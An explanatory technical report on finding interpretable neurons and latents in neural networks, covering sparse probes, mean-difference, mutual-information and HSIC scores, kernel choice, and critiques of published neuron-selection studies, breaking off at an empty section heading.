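# Sparse probing and dependence-based selection of interpretable units in neural networks

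## Neurons, concepts and probes

Sparse probing and dependence-based selection are methods for finding which internal variables of a trained neural network track a property that people can name, such as "this text is French". A network may have thousands to millions of these variables. Training sets the network's weights without labelling the variables, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Sparse probing trains a classifier to predict the property from only a handful of variables. Dependence-based selection scores variables, singly or in groups, by how strongly their activity depends on the property. Both use ideas from an older branch of statistics that picks a few useful variables out of many, and both have the same persistent problem. When there are very many candidates, the best one tends to look good even if none of them is related to the property.

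### The MLP layer

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which its layers read from and add their results to. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). That paper brought sparse probing to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

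Leaving out a normalisation step, an MLP layer takes the residual vector h and computes

a = σ(Wh + b)

new h = h + Va + c

The matrix W forms d weighted sums of the entries of h, and b shifts them. The function σ acts on each sum separately. The simplest choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero; the GELU is a smoother version. V then turns the d results back into a vector of the residual stream's size, which the layer adds to the stream. A neuron is one entry of a, the output of σ, and has a single value per token. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

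Many recent models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use a gated version of this layer (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). Each gated neuron has two weighted sums, g and u, and its activation is σ(g) · u. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls that product the "neuron". It can take large positive or negative values, so "active" no longer simply means "above zero".

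### Why look at single neurons at all

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study mostly from the AI company Anthropic, gives an argument for expecting the coordinates of a to mean more than those of h. Suppose we multiply everything the network writes into the residual stream by an invertible matrix M, and multiply by the inverse of M wherever a layer reads from the stream. Normalisation aside, the two changes cancel, so the network makes the same predictions as before, but every coordinate of the stream now holds a different mixture of the old ones. The architecture does not favour the old coordinates over the new, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate of the stream to stand for anything.

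The same trick fails for neurons because σ is applied between the rotation and its inverse. Suppose two of the weighted sums are (1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can reorder neurons without changing what the network computes, but we can't freely mix them. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. There is also some pressure for concepts to align with this basis, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity. Gurnee and colleagues point out that two concepts sharing a neuron may interfere, while concepts on separate neurons can vary independently.

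That is a reason to look, but it doesn't guarantee finding anything. The argument also applies only to a, not to the layer's output Va + c, which is a linear mixture of neurons with no privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, stress this because earlier comparisons between neurons and other kinds of unit had used the outputs. The residual stream's coordinates are slightly less arbitrary in practice than the argument suggests. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that they behave differently from random directions, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate's updates separately.

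### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and latents

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Whether concepts are unrelated is a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues would not count a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons as polysemantic, since all three are cutlery, but they would count one that fires for dice and poetry. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the neuron's activation alter the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts.

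One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction with some interference between them, which does little harm if the concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

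Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. A layer might represent no more concepts than it has neurons and still encode them along directions that do not align with individual neurons. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Researchers often try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the recorded activations of the first. In its basic form it encodes an activation vector a as z = ReLU(Ea + e), reconstructs a as Dz, and learns its weights by minimising

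‖a − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of z to zero on any given token, and λ controls how strongly. The code z is usually several times longer than a, and each of its entries is called a latent. Researchers hope that latents are closer to monosemantic than neurons are. Latents have their own elementwise nonlinearity, so it makes sense to ask what a single latent means even when the autoencoder works on the residual stream. A "unit" is any single internal variable that a method may select, whether a neuron or a latent.

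The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. In statistics, a feature is an input variable, and feature selection means choosing a few such variables, which here are units. Interpretability researchers usually mean the thing a network represents, but they disagree about what that is. Gurnee and colleagues define it as a property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage and colleagues lean towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the space of activations. Many papers also call latents "features". This report uses "concept" for a property of the input that people can recognise and label, and uses "feature" only in the phrase "feature selection".

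### Labels and probes

Every method for finding units starts from a matrix of activations and a vector of labels. A researcher runs text through the network and records the activations of d units at n tokens in a matrix X with n rows and d columns. The vector y labels each row 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For a property with many values, such as the language of a text, the researcher makes a separate 0/1 vector for each value. If the concept belongs to a whole passage, a row can hold the average activations over that passage. Gurnee and colleagues note that this averaging loses information, since a unit for French nouns and a unit for French verbs may then look alike.

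The negative examples, labeled zero in y, matter as much as the positive ones. Suppose the concept is "politician". If the negative examples are all names of other people, a unit that responds to anything political will look like a politician unit. If they are random tokens, a unit that responds to any person's name will also look like one.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts y from X. A linear probe multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "present" when the total is positive:

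s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit the weights, models the probability that the concept is present as 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. A dense probe may use all d weights. Its success shows that the concept can be decoded from the layer, but not whether later layers use that information. With thousands of non-zero weights, it also hardly narrows down which units carry the information. A k-sparse probe has at most k non-zero weights, so it uses at most k units. With k = 1, it is a threshold on one unit.

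Judging a probe requires data that was not used to fit it. With 4,096 units and 4,000 labelled tokens, a dense linear probe can almost always reproduce the labels perfectly, even if they came from coin flips, because it has more weights than there are labels. Sparse probes are far less able to fit arbitrary labels, but searching for the k units is also a form of fitting. Researchers therefore split the data in two, choosing the units on the selection set and judging them on the test set.

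### F1 and AUROC

Take a test set of ten tokens and a 1-sparse probe that predicts "French" whenever its unit's activation exceeds 1.0. The four French tokens have activations 2.1, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.3, and the six others 1.6, 1.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The probe flags five tokens, three of them rightly. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are French, 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of French tokens that the probe flags, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines them as

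F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.67 here. F1 is high only if both parts are high. The parts are informative separately too: Gurnee and colleagues read high recall with low precision as a sign that the unit is polysemantic or tracks something broader than the concept, and the opposite pattern as a possible sign of something narrower, such as French nouns only.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the French token has the higher activation in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A unit unrelated to the concept has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

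The two measures can differ widely when a concept is rare. If each of the six non-French tokens appeared ten times instead of once, the same unit would still have an AUROC of 0.83. But its precision would drop to 3/23, or 0.13, and its F1 to 0.22, because French would make up a smaller share of the data.

### Which k units?

The search for single units in language models owes much to a recurrent network (an older design that reads text in order and carries a state along) that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text. They fitted a logistic regression to its 4,096 units, with a penalty that drives weights towards zero, and noticed one unit that tracked whether a review was positive. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews with 92.30%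 accuracy, against 92.88% for all the units together, and holding it at 1 or −1 steered the reviews that the network wrote. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier without the unit and found accuracy on film reviews almost unchanged (91.77%, from 92.28% in their own runs); on a second set of reviews, 100 units picked at random usually beat it. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, had meanwhile turned the search into a general procedure. They trained a penalised linear probe for linguistic properties such as parts of speech, ranked units by the size of their weights, and tested the ranking by setting units to zero. (They used "neuron" for any dimension of a representation, which is wider than the usage here.)

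Ranking units with a dense probe and keeping the top k may not give the best set of k. If two units are near-duplicates and each predicts the concept well, the ranking may put them first and second, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. Pairing the first with a weaker unit that fires on exactly the cases they miss would work better. A k-sparse probe should use the best subset of k units, but the number of possible subsets, "d choose k", grows very fast. With 4,096 units there are about 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion triples and nearly 10 quadrillion sets of five. The general problem of finding the best subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. A method can score units one at a time and keep the top k, score whole groups for their joint dependence on the label, or build the limit on k into the probe's training. These approaches can select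 different units from the same X and y.

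## Scoring each unit against a concept

The simplest of these approaches scores each unit separately. A score takes one unit's column of X and the labels y and returns one number. Scores differ in the kinds of relationship they can detect and in whether rescaling a unit changes its score. Of the n tokens, n₊ have the concept and n₋ do not.

### Mean difference, correlation and the F-statistic

The mean difference Δ is the unit's average activation over the n₊ tokens minus its average over the n₋ others. In the earlier example, the unit's average activation is 1.25 on the four French tokens and 0.50 on the six others, so Δ = 0.75. Computing Δ for every unit in a layer takes one pass over the data, so this score requires the least computation.

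A unit whose activation drops on French text has a negative Δ. Gurnee and colleagues mention the absolute difference in their main text but give the signed difference in their appendix. Anyone who selects the units with the highest signed values will miss units like this.

Δ also depends on scale. Suppose unit A is on average 2 higher on French text, with a standard deviation of 10, and unit B is on average 0.5 higher, with a standard deviation of 1. Δ puts A first, although B separates the two groups better. Pearson's correlation fixes this by dividing by s, the unit's standard deviation over all n tokens. With 0/1 labels it reduces to

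r = Δ · √(n₊n₋) / (n · s)

If half the tokens are French, r is 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B.

The F-statistic comes from the analysis of variance. It compares how far the group averages lie from the overall average with how widely the tokens scatter around their own group's average:

F = [n₊(x̄₊ − x̄)² + n₋(x̄₋ − x̄)²] / [W / (n − 2)]

Here x̄₊, x̄₋ and x̄ are the averages over the French tokens, the other tokens and all tokens, and W is the sum of each token's squared deviation from its own group's average. The example gives 1.35 / (3.97/8) = 2.7. A version for more than two groups can score a unit against all languages at once, which Δ can't do.

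With two groups, F equals (n − 2)r²/(1 − r²), which increases with |r|, so F and |r| rank units identically. Ranking by |Δ| can give a different order on raw activations, but standardising each unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 makes s the same for all units, so |Δ| then gives the same ranking.

F grows with the amount of data. A unit with r = 0.1 has an F of about 10 on 1,000 tokens and about 101 on 10,000. This doesn't matter when ranking units on one data set, but it makes F a poor measure of how strong a relationship is.

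All of these scores compare averages, so they are zero for any unit whose average activation is the same with and without the concept, however different the two distributions are. *Feature Selection via ℓ1-Penalized Squared-Loss Mutual Information* (Jitkrittum, Hachiya and Sugiyama, 2012) gives the standard example. If Y = X² and X is symmetrically distributed around zero, the correlation is zero even though X determines Y completely.

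Δ also fails to distinguish rare, strong activation from consistent, weak activation. Suppose one unit activates at 50 on 1% of French tokens and at 0 on all other tokens, while a second activates at 0.5 on every French token and at 0 on everything else. Both have Δ = 0.5, but the second detects French perfectly, while the first would miss 99% of French tokens. F separates them because the first unit's activations vary widely within the French group.

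### Mutual information

Mutual information covers differences of any shape. It is the average, over tokens, of

log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the joint probability density of activation and label, and p(x) and p(y) are the separate ones. It is zero exactly when the activation and the label are independent. For a yes/no label it can't exceed the label's entropy, which is log 2, or about 0.69, when the classes are balanced. Rescaling a unit leaves it unchanged.

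The densities are unknown, so the usual approach is to sort activations into bins and count, but the estimate then depends on the choice of bins. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, showed that the estimate equals the entropy of the label when each bin holds a single point, as though the activation determined the label, and falls to zero when one bin holds every point. Some intermediate bin size gives the right value, but that size depends on the shape of the distributions. On two collections of 10,000-point data sets that differed only in that shape, the best bin size was about 100 points for one and about 600 for the other.

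Ross's own estimator uses distances between neighbours instead, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to score neurons. For token i, find the q-th nearest token with the same label, where "nearest" means closest in activation. Then count the tokens of either label that lie no further away than that one, and call the count c. The contribution of token i is

ψ(n) − ψ(nᵢ) + ψ(q) − ψ(c)

where nᵢ is the number of tokens with the same label as token i, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is the average contribution over all tokens.

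The expression is roughly the logarithm of (q/c) / (nᵢ/n), which compares the share of same-label tokens nearby with their share overall. If 2,000 of 10,000 tokens are French, and a French token's third-nearest French neighbour is its sixth-nearest neighbour overall, then French tokens make up about half of the neighbourhood but only a fifth of the data, so the token contributes 0.83. If French tokens were no more common nearby than elsewhere, contributions would average near zero. The user has to choose q, but any low number works, and Ross recommends 3.

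The derivation assumes that activations vary continuously. ReLU neurons and autoencoder latents violate this assumption because they are exactly zero on many tokens. Thousands of tokens then tie for nearest neighbour at distance zero, and the count c depends on how the software breaks ties. One remedy is to add a little random noise to the activations.

Mutual information also has no sign, and it doesn't measure what form the relationship takes. A unit can have the highest possible score and still be nearly useless to a linear probe, which can only put a threshold on the unit's activation.

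### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion can also detect relationships of any shape, but without estimating densities. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced it as a measure of dependence, and *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) used it to select features.

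HSIC compares pairs of tokens using two similarity functions, called kernels: k(x, x′) for activations and l(y, y′) for labels. If the unit tracks the concept, tokens with similar labels should tend to have similar activations, so k and l should be high for the same pairs.

The formal definition rests on the fact that a valid kernel is always an inner product. There is a map φ that turns each activation into a vector, possibly with infinitely many entries, such that k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. A second map θ does the same for labels and l. The cross-covariance operator is

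C = E[(φ(x) − μₓ) ⊗ (θ(y) − μᵧ)]

where E is the expected value over tokens, μₓ and μᵧ are the averages of φ(x) and θ(y), and ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. When both vectors are finite, C is just a table of covariances, with one row for each entry of φ and one column for each entry of θ. HSIC is the sum of the squares of everything in the table, which mathematicians call the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm. With φ(x) = x and θ(y) = y the table has a single entry, and HSIC is the squared covariance of activation and label. A richer φ, containing x², x³ and so on, adds covariances that can be non-zero when that one is zero.

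Nobody has to write φ out, because HSIC depends only on the kernels. For two tokens (x, y) and (x′, y′) drawn independently,

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] · E[l(y, y′)] − 2 E[k̄(x) l̄(y)]

where k̄(x) is the average similarity between x and the activation of a random token, and l̄(y) is the same for labels.

To estimate HSIC from n tokens, put all the pairwise similarities into two n × n matrices, K for activations and L for labels. The original estimator is

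HSIC_b = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and H = I − 11ᵀ/n. (I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.) Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. The estimator is slightly biased upwards, because the diagonals of K and L compare each token with itself, and a token always matches itself in both respects. For kernels that give identical points a similarity of 1, such as the Gaussian, the bias for an unrelated unit is about (1 − average k)(1 − average l)/n. So units whose activations are more spread out get a bigger undeserved bonus, though on 10,000 tokens it is below 0.0001.

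Song and colleagues removed the bias. Let K̃ and L̃ be K and L with their diagonals set to zero. Then

HSIC_u = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

has exactly HSIC as its expected value. It can come out negative when the true value is near zero.

The kernels determine which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. Gretton and colleagues proved that if both kernels are universal and the data lie in a closed and bounded range, HSIC is zero if and only if activation and label are independent. A kernel is universal if weighted sums of it can approximate any continuous function on that range to any accuracy. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ(x − x′)²) is universal, but the linear kernel xx′ is not. For a two-valued label, the linear kernel yy′ is sufficient because every function of the label is a straight line through two points, so the choice that matters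 is the activation kernel k.

This measure takes much more computation than the mean difference. For 10,000 tokens, K has 100 million entries, and each unit needs its own K, though L is the same for every unit. Gurnee and colleagues' largest model has 524,288 neurons, so scoring all of them requires about 50 trillion entries per concept. The mean difference needs 10,000 activations per neuron.

### The mean difference as a special case of HSIC

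With a suitable choice of kernels, HSIC turns into the mean difference. Follow Song and colleagues in replacing each label with a weight ρ, equal to 1/n₊ if the concept is present and −1/n₋ if it is absent, and let l be the product of two weights. Then L = ρρᵀ. The weights add up to zero, since n₊ · (1/n₊) − n₋ · (1/n₋) = 0, so subtracting their average changes nothing and HLH = L. Therefore

tr(KHLH) = tr(KL) = ρᵀKρ

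Now let k be linear, so that K = xxᵀ, where x is the column of the unit's activations. This gives

ρᵀKρ = (ρᵀx)² = (x̄₊ − x̄₋)² = Δ²

and HSIC_b = Δ²/(n − 1)². The divisor is the same for every unit, so ranking by linear HSIC and ranking by |Δ| give the same list. (For HSIC_u, which leaves out the diagonals, this holds only approximately.)

Any two-valued coding of the labels, such as 0/1 or −1/+1, gives the same ranking of units as ρ, because centring turns it into a multiple of ρ, with the same factor for every unit. But with ρ, Δ² has the same divisor however common the concept is, so scores for different concepts are comparable.

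For any other kernel, ρᵀKρ is the average similarity of two present tokens, plus that of two absent tokens, minus twice the average similarity of a present and an absent token. This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is called "maximum" because the MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function from a certain family can produce. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of methods, "MMD" instead stands for "maximum mean difference", which means taking the neurons with the largest Δ. The two agree, up to squaring, only when the kernel is linear.

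HSIC with a linear kernel also ranks units by r², and hence by F, if the units are standardised first. Kernel target alignment, an older score, is tr(KL) divided by the product of the two matrices' Frobenius norms. Researchers often skip the division, which leaves ρᵀKρ again. Song, Bedo and colleagues (2007), in *Gene selection via the BAHSIC family of algorithms*, found that several well-known methods for picking disease-related genes were also instances of HSIC with particular kernels. Song, Smola and colleagues (2012) extended the list in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization*. So choosing between these scores largely means choosing a kernel and how to scale the units.

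### A unit with equal averages

The kernel matters in the following example. The concept is present on half the tokens, which are labeled +1, and absent on the rest, which are labeled −1. A unit's activation is 0 whenever the concept is present, and −1 or +1 equally often when it is absent.

The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is log 2, the maximum. But the average activation is 0 in both groups. Δ, r, F and linear HSIC are therefore all 0, the AUROC is 0.5, and a logistic regression on this unit learns a weight of zero.

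Now use the Gaussian kernel k = exp(−(x − x′)²). Its value is 1 for equal activations, e⁻¹ = 0.368 for 0 and ±1, and e⁻⁴ = 0.018 for −1 and +1. Two present tokens always have similarity 1. Two absent tokens have similarity 1 or 0.018 with equal chance, which averages 0.509. The labels average zero, so the last two terms of the HSIC formula vanish and only E[k(x, x′) yy′] remains. Half of all pairs have equal labels (yy′ = 1) and half have different ones (yy′ = −1), so

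HSIC = ½ · (1 + 0.509)/2 − ½ · 0.368 ≈ 0.19

A ReLU neuron can't produce exactly this pattern because its output is never negative, but it could output 1 when the concept is present and 0 or 2 when it is absent. A gated neuron could produce the exact pattern, since it can take large values of either sign. Whether trained networks contain many such units is an empirical question, and the standard procedure makes them hard to find. Before running any of their slower methods, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest mean differences, and even their smallest model has 2,048 per layer. This step would probably have removed a neuron like the one above before they computed its mutual information. Their finding that simple and elaborate scores lead to similar probes is therefore weak evidence about such neurons, especially because the final probe was linear.

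Some evidence suggests that linear kernels are often enough. In the gene selection experiments, variables chosen with a linear kernel generally gave the best classification, and non-linear kernels helped when the data had strong non-linearities. This may not hold for neurons, but another reason to consider a linear kernel is that a detector that can find every kind of pattern also has more ways to respond to noise.

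### Choosing the kernel's width

The width of a Gaussian kernel determines how far apart two activations can be and still count as similar. In exp(−γ(x − x′)²), a smaller γ makes the kernel wider. The table gives the HSIC of the unit above for several values of γ, first as described and then with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to its activations.

| γ | HSIC, exact activations | HSIC, noisy activations |
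| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

If the kernel is very wide, k is close to 1 − γ(x − x′)², and centring removes everything except 2γxx′. A wide Gaussian kernel is therefore almost linear and has the same problem with this unit. If the kernel is very narrow, no two noisy activations count as similar, K approaches the identity matrix, and the score no longer reflects the dependence. HSIC is zero only under independence at every width, but at a bad width its value may be too small to distinguish from zero.

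Jitkrittum and colleagues note that there is no known objective criterion for choosing the kernel. The popular rule of thumb sets the width to the median distance between pairs of data points. This rule fails for sparse units. If a unit is exactly zero on more than about 71% of tokens, as most sparse autoencoder latents are, more than half of all pairs are both zero, so the median distance is zero.

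Song and colleagues typically standardised each variable and set γ to 1/(2d), where d is the number of variables in the kernel, so γ is ½ for a single unit. The example unit has a variance of ½, so standardising it multiplies its activations by √2, and the rule gives the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) used above. Zeros cause no problem for this rule, but the standard deviation of a rarely active unit depends heavily on its few largest activations, so the kernel width does too.

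Jitkrittum and colleagues instead favour a variant of mutual information that replaces the logarithm with a squared difference, partly because they can then choose the kernel by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest).

### How precise is the estimate?

Song and colleagues also bounded the error of HSIC_u. If both kernels take values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

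|HSIC_u − HSIC| ≤ 8 √(log(2/δ) / n)

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.15, which is very loose. To apply the bound to the unit in the example, we need a different label kernel, because the product of two ±1 labels can be negative. A kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 for different ones halves the HSIC, to 0.097. Although the unit determines the concept perfectly, 10,000 tokens are too few to rule out a true HSIC of zero with this bound, and we would need about 25,000.

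In practice, estimates are far more precise than this bound suggests. For a unit unrelated to a balanced concept, the standard deviation of HSIC_u is below 0.0001 at n = 10,000, according to large-sample theory. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every possible distribution. Song and colleagues took it to imply that repeated samples should lead to the same selection. This is right for large enough n, but the bound gives it little support at the sample sizes people use. The bound also applies to one unit fixed in advance, whereas a selector reports the best of thousands.

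### Saliency and selectivity

A high score for French doesn't mean that a unit is specific to French, since it might score just as highly for Spanish. Two papers from 2026 pair a score for the strength of the association with one for its specificity. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for units that respond to one concept only. (A "grandmother cell" is neuroscientists' name for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.)

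Knauer and Rodner studied TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, which reads labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows. The tables described emergency department visits to a Boston hospital, with 64 input variables such as heart rate and previous admissions. TabPFN had to predict four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, and hospitalisation. The concepts were patients' diagnoses, coded in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) at three levels of detail, from 24 broad categories to 5,684 specific codes. The units were the 192 coordinates of the embedding after each of 12 layers, 2,304 in all. Knauer and Rodner call these neurons, but they are layer outputs, so the argument for expecting single neurons to be meaningful doesn't apply to them.

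For each concept, they ranked the units by their mutual information with that concept. A unit's saliency for the concept, which they also call surprisal, is the negative log of the share of units that score at least as high. Its selectivity for the concept is that saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts at that level.

Because saliency depends only on a unit's rank, some unit always has a high value. Ties aside, the top unit for any concept has a saliency of log 2,304 = 7.74, the second 7.05 and the third 6.64, even with random labels. The maximum of 7.74 reported in the paper is therefore no evidence of structure. The units with the best combinations of saliency and selectivity on the four tasks had saliencies of 6.13, 5.80, 5.80 and 7.74, which correspond to ranks of fifth, seventh, seventh and first for their concepts.

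The significance test has the same limitation. It takes the smaller of two p-values, one for saliency and one for selectivity, and multiplies it by twice the number of unit-concept pairs to correct for the size of the search. The p-value for saliency can't be smaller than 1/2,304, so after the multiplication it is never below 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance effectively depends on selectivity alone.

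Two of the four results were significant on that basis. In the intensive care task, a unit in layer 12 had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations and chromosomal abnormalities (p = 0.000002). In the hospitalisation task, a unit in layer 8 had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents (p = 0.006). The other two selectivities, 0.53 and 0.30, were not significant. Most units were neither salient nor selective, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells.

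Even the two significant results are doubtful, because the test assumes that a unit's saliencies for different concepts are independent. Diagnoses occur together, so a unit that carries little information about one common diagnosis probably carries little about the others. If a unit is in the bottom 5% for 23 of the 24 broad categories and in the top 5% for the remaining one, its 23 low saliencies add up to at most 1.18 and its high one is at least 3.0, so its selectivity is at least 0.72. The corrected p-value under the test is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But if the 23 ranks moved together perfectly and the remaining rank were independent of them, one unit in 400, or about six of the 2,304, would fit this description by chance. Knauer and Rodner list dependence between layers and between codes among the test's limitations.

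Their follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), presents an interactive tool that fixes much of this. Saliency is now the mutual information itself, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, so a network with no relation to a concept gets low values throughout. Selectivity is still a unit's saliency for one concept as a share of its total. A permutation test replaces the independence assumptions. It shuffles the patients' diagnoses many times and recomputes both scores to see how high they get when activations and diagnoses are unrelated. Each shuffle moves a patient's whole set of diagnoses together, which preserves the correlations between diagnoses. The test then uses the largest score in each shuffle to correct for searching over many unit-concept pairs.

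The second study applied the tool to a newer TabPFN with 24 layers, on the same four tasks, and dropped any diagnosis with fewer than 100 cases. Fewer than 47 of the 4,608 units (less than 1%) were significantly salient and selective. For predicting death, the units with the best combinations of the two scores responded to cancers, obesity, electrolyte disorders and circulatory disease. For the other three tasks, they responded to mental disorders and depression, and for hospitalisation also to heart failure. Congenital malformations and transport accidents no longer appear, although the study again included 24 broad categories. The model, the data and the scores had all changed, so it isn't possible to tell which change removed them.

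Selectivity remains hard to compare across concept sets of different sizes. A unit that responded equally to every concept would have a selectivity of 1/24 (0.042) among the broad categories and 1/354 (0.003) among the remaining specific codes. As expected, the significant pairs fell into two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad categories.

Both papers compare this search with sparse probes that pick one unit per concept, and report that the probes missed some or all of the best pairs. This result was guaranteed, because the search goes through every pair and keeps those with the best saliency and selectivity, so no other method can beat it on those two measures. The comparison shows that probes optimise something else, but it doesn't show that they choose worse units.

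A unit's score can also depend heavily on the network's inputs, as an example in *ConceptTracer* shows. Unit 162 in layer 0 responds to a group of electrolyte disorders, and its saliency is 0.12 lower for volume depletion, a related diagnosis. One of the network's input variables is a flag for fluid and electrolyte disorders, which combines these diagnoses. Knauer and colleagues interpret the difference in saliency as the network telling them apart. But a first-layer unit that did little more than copy the flag would also have high mutual information with these diagnoses, and the value would be higher for whichever one the flag tracked more closely.

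## Choosing groups of units with HSIC

A score computed from one unit at a time can miss a concept that shows only in a combination of units. Suppose one neuron is at +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, and a second neuron does the same for the verb. The concept "subject and verb disagree in number" is then present exactly when the two neurons differ, a relation called XOR ("exclusive or"). If all four combinations are equally common, learning that the subject is plural doesn't change the odds of a disagreement. Mutual information, HSIC and all other single-unit scores are therefore 0 for both neurons, although together the neurons determine the concept.

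HSIC can also score the pair as a whole, with a kernel that compares vectors instead of single activations. The Gaussian kernel becomes exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖² adds up the squared differences over the units in the group. Label disagreement +1 and agreement −1. The labels average zero, so HSIC reduces to E[k(x, x′) yy′]. Here yy′ = x₁x₁′ · x₂x₂′, and the kernel is also a product with one factor per neuron, so the expected value splits in two:

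HSIC = E[e^(−γ(x₁−x₁′)²) x₁x₁′] · E[e^(−γ(x₂−x₂′)²) x₂x₂′] = ((1 − e^(−4γ))/2)²

In each factor, the neuron has the same value on both tokens half of the time, which contributes 1, and different values the other half, which contributes −e^(−4γ). With γ = 1/4, HSIC is about 0.10. If the kernel includes only the first neuron, the second factor becomes E[x₂x₂′], which is 0, so HSIC is also 0.

A linear probe fails on this pair even if it reads the right two neurons. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The outputs for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) add up to 2b, and so do the outputs for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). A perfect probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or negative. The best possible weights get three of the four combinations right, but logistic regression sets both weights to zero and performs at chance.

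If a layer holds a concept only as the XOR of two neurons, it seems better to say that the layer carries what is needed to compute the concept, and to keep "represents" for layers where the network has computed it. Two neurons in a later layer could extract the concept, since ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 2 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they agree. But if that were enough to count as representing it, a layer of 8,192 independent two-valued neurons would represent all 33.5 million of its pairwise XORs, nearly all of which are useless to the network and have no name. On this view, missing XOR pairs is a smaller loss than it first appears, because if a network does track agreement errors, some later layer probably has a unit or direction for them that a simpler method can find.

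Choosing units in groups can also bring in units that are independent of the concept. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, distinguish a variable that depends on the experimental condition from one that still depends on it when all the other variables are known. They wrote about brain recordings, but the distinction also applies to neural networks. Suppose neuron A equals the label plus some unrelated signal, and neuron B equals the unrelated signal alone. B is independent of the concept, yet A − B recovers the label exactly, so a good method for choosing pairs will choose B. Choosing groups can also leave out units that depend on the concept. If the concept affects C only through A, then C depends on the concept but adds no information about it once A is known.

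### BAHSIC and FOHSIC

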